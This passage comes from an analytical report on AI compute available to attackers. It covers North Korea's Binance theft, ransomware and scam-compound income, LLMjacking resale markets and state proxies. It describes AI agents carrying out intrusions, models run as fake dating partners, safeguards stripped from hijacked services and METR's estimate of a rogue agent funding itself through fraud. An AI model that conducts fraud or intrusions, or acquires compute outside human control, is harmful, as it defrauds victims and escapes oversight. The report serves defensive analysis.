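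Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, said the thieves had used fake job interviews and the company's internal AI tool, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). A fuller account in SBS's *핵미사일보다 치명적인 한 방…AI 달고 8조 원 털어간 북한 해커들* (2026) dates the first break-in to June, when an engineer installed a tampered copy of an AI coding program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's work and colleagues. In September they interviewed a second engineer for a fake job and sent him a coding test, which infected his work computer without triggering Binance's security software. In October they misused the internal AI tool to reach the computers of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. From there they got into the system that approves withdrawals and disguised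 their own requests as customers' requests.

The attackers spent five months on the operation, which required patience and believable people above all. There is no sign that it used much compute, and some of the AI it used belonged to the victim.

The attribution to North Korea is probable but not proven. The FBI and TRM Labs both named TraderTraitor. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) did too, based on how the money moved in the first hours. Fake recruiters and infected coding tests are also typical of the group. But the FBI did not publish its evidence, as Monitorul de Galati's *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord în jaful de 6,3 miliarde* (2026) notes. President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026), and Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, rejected the accusation. Without the Binance theft, TRM's total for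 2026 would be about $1 billion.

The regime also keeps much less than its hackers steal. TRM Labs reports that nearly $2.7 billion of the money stolen from Binance was frozen and that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets nobody can freeze. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says that TraderTraitor immediately hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, some of that $2.4 billion already belongs to the launderers.

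Even a fraction of it would pay for a great deal of AI. At the earlier upper price of $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, $2.4 billion would rent

$2.4 billion / $50,000 = 48,000 H100-equivalents for a year

The money stolen in 2025 would have been enough to rent about 40,000 chips. If only a tenth of the $2.4 billion reached the regime, it could still rent 4,800 chips. Renting a dozen chips for 11 days, enough for a campaign like Vapor Panda's, would cost about $18,000.

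These sums show that money does not limit North Korea's use of AI for ordinary hacking, but they do not mean that it could secretly acquire a large amount of compute. Any data centre owner would want to know who was renting 48,000 chips, and could cut off North Korea's access after finding out. The government also has other uses for the money, above all its weapons programmes.

### Few chips, but out of reach

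An attacker's small share of compute doesn't mean that responsible actors can stop it, though the majority argument tends to rest on that assumption. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute and is subject to orders from American courts. North Korea has almost none, and no foreign court can compel its government to act.

Law enforcement can usually reach only the parts of a state's operation that are abroad. In 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the WannaCry attack and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They later charged him and two others with further schemes, including attempts to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The charges restrict where the men can travel, but the United States can't arrest them while they stay in North Korea.

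People who help them in the United States have no such protection. North Korean workers who hold American jobs under false identities need someone there to keep their company laptops running. SBS reports that in September 2026 the FBI and federal prosecutors in Texas searched more than 40 homes suspected of housing these "laptop farms" and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. Such raids deprive the regime of income and access, but it can recruit new helpers.

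The pursuit of the Binance money shows the same limit. Much of it was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar, which their issuers can freeze. The thieves accepted a loss of about 12% on $325 million to exchange these quickly for ether, which has no issuer. Chainalysis found that freezes began less than an hour after the theft and eventually covered about 42% of the total. The issuers could do this because they had technical control of the tokens. Extra compute may have helped investigators trace the money, but it could not have frozen any bitcoin.

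### Does weakness contain North Korea?

Barak's claim that relative weakness contains North Korea is right about conquest, since nothing the country has done with computers has changed who governs another country. Its largest theft did not ruin the victim either. Binance said it had covered the losses with more than $6.34 billion of its own funds (The Korea Times, *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered*, 2026).

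North Korea's record suggests that an attacker can do serious damage with little AI compute of its own. *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which North Korean hackers allegedly damaged thousands of computers in retaliation for a film. The WannaCry attack, also attributed to North Korea, disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. By TRM's count, North Korea's share of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks worldwide rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in the first ten months of 2026. North Korea is one of the poorest countries in the world, and the United States and its allies held most of the AI compute during those years.

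The comparison with nuclear weapons partly explains why. A nuclear weapon is useful to North Korea mainly while it remains unfired, because firing it would bring destruction in return. A theft pays off immediately and has never provoked retaliation on that scale, so the regime has little reason to hold back despite its weakness. Its poverty also gives it a stronger motive to steal than a rich state would have.

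The two kinds of containment also affect each other. The US State Department says that cybercrime helps finance North Korea's weapons programmes, and PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) cites a UN estimate that cybercrime amounts to 13% of the country's GDP. The estimate is second-hand and predates the Binance theft, but if it is even roughly right, hacking now offsets some of the economic weakness that Barak relies on to contain North Korea.

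## What ransomware and fraud income could buy in AI compute

Criminals can also afford AI compute. At late-2026 prices, a large ransomware gang could rent about 170 H100s for a year with 5% of its income, and a scam business with 10,000 workers could rent about 2,500. Both amounts are tiny shares of the world's chips, but a dozen H100s could have done the part of Vapor Panda's campaign that can be counted. Criminals have more money than ordinary attacks require, so something other than money must limit their use of AI.

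### Losses, income and profit

When a victim loses $100 to fraud, the gang may receive less because banks recover some transfers and money launderers keep a share. The amount the gang receives is its gross income, and its profit is what remains after it pays for workers, buildings, bribes and stolen passwords. The best-known cybercrime figures differ in which of these amounts they measure.

The ransomware figure is the closest to gross income. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs also threaten to publish stolen data. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments to these gangs in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The firm gathers the gangs' cryptocurrency addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and the companies that help victims, as the security training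 organisation SANS explains, and adds up the payments to those addresses. It expects the total to rise to about $900 million as it identifies more addresses, just as the 2024 total rose from $813 million to $892 million. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, notes that blockchain firms report only what they can prove with near certainty, so their totals are probably too low.

Victims filed just over a million complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion the year before, according to SecurityWeek. The FBI attributed $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier by email and has a company send money to the wrong account. The complaints include only $32.3 million for ransomware, according to CyberScoop, about a twenty-fifth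 of what Chainalysis traced worldwide. Many victims are outside the United States, and companies that pay a ransom presumably often keep quiet about it.

Income from scam compounds is the hardest to measure. These are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where large workforces, many of them trafficked, run online fraud. A report by the UN human rights office, summarised by UN Geneva (2026), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers in the region and annual revenue of around $64 billion worldwide, of which the Mekong countries may account for more than $43.8 billion. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body founded by Congress, published the same two revenue figures in 2024. The Mekong figure equals exactly $400 a day for each of 300,000 workers, 365 days a year, so it looks like a headcount multiplied by an assumed daily take. An error in either number would change the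 total by the same proportion.

Blockchain tracing gives a much lower figure than $64 billion. ForkLog reported that Chainalysis had recorded $14 billion of income from cryptocurrency scams in 2025 and thought the final total could exceed $17 billion. The $64 billion figure may still be right, because compounds also collect money by bank transfer and tracing misses many wallets. But the two estimates differ by a factor of about four, so the higher one is best treated as a rough guess.

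In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put the scam centres' annual "profits" at just under $40 billion, according to Fortune, but it probably meant the proceeds of fraud before most costs. If the Mekong compounds took in $43.8 billion, a profit that large would leave less than $4 billion for guards, rent, bribes, laundering and the upkeep of 300,000 people.

A newer UNODC figure is larger because it measures losses. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) gives losses of up to $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, and McPherson of Reuters gives the low end of the range as $88.3 billion. The estimate includes what victims in those countries lost, no matter who robbed them, but not what Americans and Europeans lost to the compounds.

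| Measure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments, 2025 | $820 million, expected to reach $900 million | gross income, traced |
| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | losses, as victims report them |
| Scam compounds worldwide | around $64 billion a year | gross income, estimated |
| Scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion | losses, estimated |

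These figures leave out hackers who steal directly from cryptocurrency exchanges. Most of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 went to a state. North Korea took about 59% of the total of more than $3.4 billion, according to the Chainalysis count in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025).

### Why the trillions are not income

Companies and officials often say that cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year. A common source is Cybersecurity Ventures, an American research firm, which forecast $10.5 trillion for 2025. Its definition includes lost productivity, repairs and damaged reputations as well as stolen money. Attackers do not profit from most of these costs.

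The ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all the world's ransomware gangs received that year. Damage can far exceed the attackers' income because an idle factory is a large cost to its owner but earns the gang nothing.

Smaller estimates can mislead in the same way. The Consumer Federation of America puts American losses from online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation takes the FBI's complaints and scales them up about sevenfold to account for unreported crimes. The result may be a fair guess at the harm, but it depends heavily on that multiplier and still measures victims' losses rather than criminals' income.

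### What an H100 costs to rent

Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) lists prices of about $2 to $12 an hour for an H100 without a long contract, with most offers between $2 and $7 and a market median near $3.39. It was published by Akash, which sells such rentals, but other surveys found similar prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found offers from $1.49 to $6.98, with Amazon charging $5.97 for prepaid capacity. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the list prices of 75 providers, has the lowest median, $1.60 in November 2026, but that figure covers a group of chips that includes older and weaker ones.

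At $3.39 an hour, one H100 costs

$3.39 × 8,760 hours ≈ $29,700 a year

Using Sarı's median would lower this to about $14,000, and using Amazon's price would raise it to about $52,300, close to the $50,000 upper price derived earlier from Anthropic's deal with xAI. Demand has pushed prices up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%.

An attacker can also pay for tokens instead of chips. At DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash of $0.15 per million tokens of new input, the planning agents' input for one Vapor Panda intrusion would cost at most $210.

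### A ransomware gang and a scam conglomerate

Ransomware gangs' incomes have to be guessed because nobody publishes audited accounts for them. The security company Arete (2026) found that three groups, Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom, accounted for more than a third of the ransomware and extortion cases it handled in the first half of 2026. If payments are proportional to cases, each group earns roughly an eighth of total payments, or about $100 million a year. Some of that goes to affiliates, the hackers who carry out the attacks with the group's software.

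If the scam conglomerate had 10,000 workers who each brought in $400 a day, the amount implied by the UN's figures, its gross income would be $1.46 billion a year. The table shows how many H100s each business could rent at $3.39 an hour if it spent 5% of its income on them, compared with the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| | Annual income | 5% of it | H100s for a year | Share of world total |
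|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ransomware gang | $100 million | $5 million | 170 | 0.0008% |
| All ransomware gangs | $820 million | $41 million | 1,400 | 0.007% |
| Scam conglomerate | $1.46 billion | $73 million | 2,500 | 0.01% |
| All scam compounds | $64 billion | $3.2 billion | 108,000 | 0.5% |

The percentages in the last column are already out of date and overstate the attackers' share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will add 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would more than halve each percentage. At Sarı's median price of $1.60 an hour, each business could rent about twice as many chips as the table shows, but at $12 an hour it could rent less than a third of the table's figure.

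Criminals' share of AI compute is therefore far smaller than the majority argument requires, but this gives little protection against ordinary break-ins. The ransomware gang's 170 chips could run 14 campaigns of Vapor Panda's size at once and attack more than 90,000 targets in a year. If the gang bought tokens instead, $5 million would pay for almost 24,000 intrusions at the upper price of $210 each. The attacker's share matters more in the search for unknown flaws, and there the scam conglomerate, with 2,500 chips, would be far behind a state like China.

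Treating the $10.5 trillion cost of cybercrime as criminals' income overstates how much compute they could rent. By the same arithmetic, five per cent of that sum, or $525 billion, would rent nearly 18 million H100s for a year, almost nine-tenths of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025.

Even the highest estimate of scam compounds' income looks modest beside the AI industry. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion within a quarter. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about as much as all the world's scam compounds are estimated to take in. Anthropic also spends a far larger share of its income on chips. Its agreement with xAI alone costs up to $15 billion a year, more than four times what the compounds would spend at 5% of their income.

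### The Prince Group's bitcoin

A criminal business that has saved for years can spend more than its annual income. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with directing scam compounds that used forced labour. They also asked a court to confiscate about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, according to a Justice Department statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

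By the time his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the seizure in 2026, the price of bitcoin had fallen and the seized bitcoin was worth about $8.8 billion, Index.vn reported. That would still be enough to rent about 296,000 H100s for a year, which is 1.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and about the size of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

It is hard to estimate the Prince Group's yearly income from the hoard, because the coins are savings and their value changes with the price of bitcoin. Chen's lawyers argue that the government has not clearly shown that the coins came from fraud or money laundering. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that it remains unclear how and when the American authorities obtained them. But if the prosecutors are right, one organisation accumulated enough money to rent a leading AI company's data centre, and lost control of it before spending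 it.

### METR's estimate for a rogue agent

In 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked whether an AI agent that had escaped human control could pay for its own compute. It estimated that an agent with 5% of the market for business email compromise could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The FBI's count for 2025 gives a lower figure of about $150 million, which is five per cent of the $3.05 billion in losses it recorded. METR's figure is still plausible, because the FBI's count misses many victims abroad and many who never file a complaint. But the count measures what victims lose, and thieves receive less than that.

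With $150 million a rogue agent could rent about 5,100 H100s for a year, and with $300 million about 10,000. It would have twice as many chips as the scam conglomerate on about a tenth of the income, because it would have to spend nearly all its money on keeping itself running. A criminal group doesn't need compute to survive and has other things to buy. It also has advantages the agent would lack at first, such as people who can open bank accounts and launderers who already trust it. METR's estimate therefore shows that fraud can finance a useful amount of compute, but it is weak evidence of how much a human gang would choose to rent.

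### What limits criminals if money does not

A cloud company would ask questions about a stranger who wanted 100,000 chips, but 170 chips is an ordinary order for a small AI business. A criminal turned away by one provider can try dozens of others. Anthropic described a French-speaking extortionist who used ten Amazon cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Most of his confirmed break-ins relied on what he found in this search and a similar one for keys to software accounts. Governments have had more success against hosting companies that knowingly serve criminals. The Record reported that American and European authorities sanctioned or charged the people behind several of them in 2025. This makes servers less reliable for gangs, but it does not affect a gang that passes as a normal customer.

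**The cost of laundering.** Criminals laundered more than $82 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). If launderers kept a fifth of a ransomware gang's money, the gang could still buy about 135 chips, down from 170. Some purchases don't need laundering. Chainalysis has identified known scammers who paid for AI tools directly in cryptocurrency, as Investment Executive reported.

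Police operations have broken up several large ransomware gangs, and Chainalysis describes what remains as smaller, independent groups, many with badly written malware. Few of them could build and run their own AI systems, but criminals have long bought services from each other. Some developers rent out ransomware by subscription and earn money even when no victim pays, and they could sell AI tools the same way. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, told Reuters that the operating model of the Asian syndicates "looks like corporate franchising", with separate departments for laundering, trafficking and data that many groups share.

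More attacks bring in more money only if the extra victims pay. The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, but their income barely changed, so average income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, which Chainalysis credits to better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators. Both reduce what a gang can earn with its compute, even if defenders add no compute of their own.

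Attacking many victims can still be profitable if each attack is cheap enough. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira used one software flaw to attack record numbers of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025. Its demands were generally low, but a higher share of victims paid than average. AI could further reduce the cost of this strategy, which is already small. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. With $210 for the AI, an intrusion would cost about $650, or about 1% of the median ransom of $59,565.

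Most of the access on sale is poor, though, and many attempts fail. Gangs are short of people who can turn a weak foothold into a payment, and AI can help with this work. Arete found that gangs increasingly use AI to search stolen data for whatever will put the most pressure on the victim. ShinyHunters is a collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One group of its suspected affiliates broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of the company's customers. The group then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work.

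### Whether AI replaces workers in scams

A case from April 2026 suggests that AI is cheaper than even the labor of the hundreds of thousands of people whom scam compounds pay badly or not at all. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people, but Claude played most of the partners. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

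A rough calculation shows what those messages would cost on an open-weight model. Suppose that for each message the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation and writes 50. The total is about 7.1 billion tokens of input and 118 million of output. On DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash that would cost

(7,100 × $0.15) + (118 × $0.60) ≈ $1,140

A person sending one message a minute for 12 hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed more than 230 people to match the AI. The model's bill works out to about $5 per person, less than the cost of feeding someone for two weeks. The studio used Claude, which costs more, but even at twenty times the price, the bill would be about $100 per person.

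The studio still hired gig workers, roughly one for every three AI characters. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which convinced suspicious customers that the app was genuine. The studio paid them for messages as well as for calls and follows. A smaller model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one, which replaced the reply Claude would have sent automatically. The studio was therefore paying people for some conversation that the AI could have handled. Anthropic does not link the studio to a compound, but a compound could also leave most of the messages to AI and use its captives mainly for the calls.

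Chainalysis found that scams with payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for other scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The difference may not be due to AI, since larger and better organised scams can more easily afford AI tools. Chainalysis also counted a scam as using AI only if it could trace the scam's cryptocurrency payments to an AI vendor, so some of the other scams probably used AI too.

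There is no good evidence yet that AI has reduced the number of people in compounds. The UN's figure of at least 300,000 is too rough to show year-to-year changes. Operators who can get both human and AI labour cheaply may use both, as the dating studio did, and reach more victims with the same number of people.

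## Stolen cloud accounts and hijacked AI services

Criminals who don't want to rent chips can steal the use of someone else's. In LLMjacking, they steal a company's credentials for an AI model and run the model at the company's expense. Analysts who count AI compute still list the chips under their responsible owner, even though the attacker is using them for as long as the theft lasts. The known thefts are far too small to change who holds most of the world's compute, but they provide enough for ordinary intrusions, and stolen access often lasts longer than an intrusion takes.

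### What attackers take

An API key is a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill for a request to an AI provider. Someone who steals a key can use the models available to that customer, up to the customer's limits. The provider can still refuse the thief's requests, but they seem to come from a legitimate business.

A whole cloud account is worth more to an attacker because companies rent servers, storage and AI services through it. An intruder with enough rights can create new keys, rent chips and switch on models that the company never used. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in several cases investigated in 2026 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, the AI services were off until the attackers turned them on. A company that uses no AI can therefore receive a very large AI bill. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約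 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an attacker who built a complete AI system in a victim's cloud account, ran it on the victim's data and applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors in the victim's name.

An intruder can also install an open-weight model on machines in a network it has already breached. Because the intruder then sends no requests to an AI company, only the victim or the victim's cloud provider could notice.

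| What the attacker takes | What it can run | Who could see the requests | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to an AI service | the provider's models | the provider | the customer or the provider |
| Cloud account | hosted models, or open-weight models on rented chips | the provider, for hosted models only | the customer or the cloud company |
| Processing power in a breached network | open-weight models | the victim | the victim or its cloud company |

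### The early cases and Storm-2139

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* reported Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day that September. Both figures are calculations of potential losses, not amounts billed to actual victims. Sysdig also found that some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people AI companies had banned or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

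Microsoft took one of the first legal actions against such a business. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and two months later it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service, disabled some of the safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

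The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and members soon began to blame each other. A civil suit can disrupt a reseller without an arrest, even when some of the defendants live where American police cannot reach them. As the case also illustrates, much stolen compute is used for purposes other than hacking, so the fraction a thief uses for attack (a in the earlier formula) may be well below 1.

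### The resale market in 2026

By 2026 companies were receiving bills as large as Sysdig had estimated. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations.

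Some groups now specialise in breaking in, and others in selling the stolen access. The sellers run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them. They charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* adds that Google found these prices on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces. The lowest price is below the $0.15 that DeepSeek charges for new input. Buyers who pay the highest prices presumably want a strong model that they cannot get under their own names, or one without safeguards, which some of the shops also sell.

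One of these services, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. Help Net Security reports that someone who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. The bill more likely covers a longer period, because otherwise each call would have cost almost $2, and Google would probably have put the highest daily loss near $1 million instead of above $100,000.

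Demand for stolen accounts seems to be growing faster than supply. ITmedia reports that both buyers and sellers became much more numerous in 2026 on the forums Google watches, while average prices for AI accounts more than doubled. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that criminals pay little for a private person's account but more for a company's, according to Infor.pl.

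### What a $100,000 theft is worth

A day's theft of $100,000 can be converted into tokens with the list price of a strong closed model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens of new input. At that price, the theft would buy

$100,000 / $5 = 20,000 million, or 20 billion, tokens

Vapor Panda's planning agents used 1.4 billion tokens of input in one intrusion, so 20 billion would be enough for about 14 such intrusions. Anthropic charged a tenth as much for repeated input. If nine-tenths of the input was repeated, the average price would fall to $0.95, and the same money would cover 75 intrusions. Paying for output as well would reduce both numbers somewhat.

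If the attacker used a cloud account to rent chips instead, Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour for an H100 gives

$100,000 / $5.97 ≈ 16,750 H100-hours

or about 700 H100s for one day. The large ransomware gang in the earlier example could rent 170 with 5% of its income. The theft would give it four times as many chips for a day, but it would need a theft of that size about every fourth day to match what it could rent all year. A $1 million theft is equal to about 41 days of the gang's rented chips.

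The victim's bill overstates what the thief gains. An attacker willing to use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash could buy 20 billion tokens of new input for about $3,000. Resale prices suggest a similarly low value. Sellers offer discounts of up to 97% on access to American models, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in LB.ua's *FT* (2026), and at that discount $100,000 of access sells for $3,000. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because the first depends on the price of Opus 4.5 and the second on the steepest discount that Google's researchers found.

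An attacker who could use an open-weight model therefore has little financial reason to steal access. Stealing makes more sense for an attacker who needs a closed model's extra ability or wants the activity traced to someone else's account.

### How long stolen access lasts

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, stole AI keys during several break-ins. Anthropic found that an attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks. In that time, the attacker broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One operator also used the stolen access to develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

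Three weeks is a long time for these groups. In one case, they stole an enterprise software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud in about three hours.

| Event | Duration |
|---|---|
| A botnet's use of leaked AI credentials, until their owner revoked them | about 24 hours |
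| Use of the ShinyHunters key | about three weeks |
| From one developer credential to control of a victim's cloud | about three hours |
| Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations | 11 days |
| The Binance theft, from first break-in to withdrawal | five months |

Even the botnet's 24 hours, in which it made millions of calls to AI models, were long enough for several quick intrusions. The ShinyHunters key lasted almost twice as long as Vapor Panda's whole campaign.

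Operations that last for months need replacement keys. An attacker would need about 17 keys a year if each lasted three weeks, or 365 if each lasted a day. Resellers make it easier to replace lost access. Red Canary's *cloud service hijacking* describes sellers who use several accounts at once so that customers keep their service when a victim closes one. Some sellers promise free replacements for blocked accounts, according to LB.ua.

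The known durations may also be too short to be typical, since investigators can measure a theft only after someone has discovered it.

### UNC6508 and models inside the victim's cloud

State-backed attackers also steal compute. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of installing open-weight models in cloud environments it had breached. Since 2023 the group has attacked academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and tried to steal unpublished AI research. It went unnoticed in some networks for more than a year, but Google has not said that the models ran for that long.

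UNC6508 more likely ran AI models in its victims' clouds to conceal its work than to gain computing power, because China has about two million H100-equivalents and hackers who already use domestic models. Running the models there kept the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. The group could also have sorted stolen documents in place and sent home only the useful ones, although Google has not reported this. Research organisations are good places to hide this work because their scientists already run large computing jobs at irregular times.

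The case weakens both kinds of control that an American supplier has over a Chinese group. The group had no account for an AI company to close, and export rules were irrelevant because the chips never left North America. A count by location would include those chips in the American 72%.

### Stolen compute in the majority argument

In Barak's inequality, stealing a share s of the world's compute raises the attackers' share from A to A + s and lowers the defenders' from D to D − s. A theft of $100,000 a day, or 700 H100s, is 0.0035% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. A thousand such thefts at once would take 3.5%, but the victims would certainly notice losing $100 million a day. Any plausible level of theft would therefore hardly change the defenders' majority share.

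The attacker's share can change much more. A gang with no chips and no money starts with A = 0, and one stolen key can give it enough compute for several intrusions. Theft therefore matters most for the poorest attackers, the group against which the majority argument should be strongest.

Hijacking an AI account can also weaken the victim's defence. Sysdig's researchers noted in 2024 that thieves who use up a company's allowance can stop it from using its own models, TechRadar reported. If the company's security team relies on the same account, it may lose its AI tools during a break-in. Some attackers run up charges to hurt the victim, which the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting, according to Business Standard (2026).

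Stolen compute is easier to take back than any other compute an attacker might have, because an owner who notices the theft can usually end it without anyone's help. LLMjacking resembles the lone rogue agent in this respect. The provider normally treats the thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer for them, so the customer's first warning is sometimes the invoice.

### Limits, alerts and short-lived credentials

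According to Infor.pl, Google's main recommendations are budget limits, spending alerts and caps on requests to each model. A limit stops the use, but an alert helps only if someone reads it in time. If the misuse costs $100,000 a day, an alert left unread over a weekend could mean $200,000 in charges. Google also advises companies to use separate keys for different models, so that a key for a simple tool cannot be used to run the most expensive models, and to block AI services in accounts that do not need them.

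Spending limits protect the owner's budget better than they protect the attacker's other victims. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a three-week theft would cost the owner at most $21,000. But at $5 per million tokens, that limit still allows 200 million tokens of new input a day, enough for one intrusion of Vapor Panda's size each week, or about five a week if nine-tenths of the input is repeated. An owner who sets the limit by how much it can afford to lose has little reason to choose a lower one.

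John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, argues in 聯合新聞網's *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起* that securing AI credentials spares the owner a runaway bill and protects the wider community from large numbers of cheap, autonomous attacks. The French retailer had no control over the key that the ShinyHunters affiliate used against it. Voluntary precautions will therefore probably be too weak, and AI providers may have to set low limits by default.

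If a credential expires after an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour instead of three weeks. This protection fails if the thief also controls an account that can issue new credentials, and several of the attackers Mandiant investigated had created hidden accounts. Companies can make such takeovers harder by using hardware security keys for staff logins, which Collier considers one of the quickest ways to reduce the risk. Ticong advises that, after a break-in, a company should look for new servers, scheduled jobs and administrator changes, because resetting a password removes none of them.

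Nobody appears to have compared losses at companies with and without these controls in a published study. The best evidence of the controls' effect is how thieves try to avoid them. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another constantly created and deleted accounts to get around usage limits. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks they happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. The controls evidently slow the thieves and make their services somewhat less reliable, though the market has still grown.

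They would do less against UNC6508's approach, because a model that runs on servers the victim already pays for may add nothing to the bill and so not trigger a spending alert. The victim has to check that each large computing job belongs to a known project and person, which is tedious for a university with hundreds of research groups.

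## Criminal groups and contractors that states tolerate or hire

A company can revoke a stolen key and a cloud provider can close an account, but the attacker can still try again. Police can stop the attacker if the government where the attacker lives allows it, so foreign victims need to know how that government relates to the attacker. If it wants the attacker caught, the victims' police can ask it for an arrest. If it protects the attacker, other countries have to penalize it for doing so. If it ordered the attack, their dispute is with the government itself.

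A proxy is a criminal group, contractor or volunteer whose attacks a state uses, directs or tolerates while denying responsibility. Public evidence suggests that Russia tolerates its leading ransomware groups and occasionally gives some of them work. AI makes a state's involvement harder to judge, because small groups can now run campaigns that would once have suggested a state was involved.

### A scale of state responsibility

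Analysts often try to identify the attacking machines before they ask which country is responsible. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, calls this "attribution fixation" and argues that policymakers may need to know who is to blame more than who did it. He proposes a ten-grade scale of responsibility, from governments that help stop an attack to governments that take part in it.

| Grade | What the government does | Case |
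|---|---|---|
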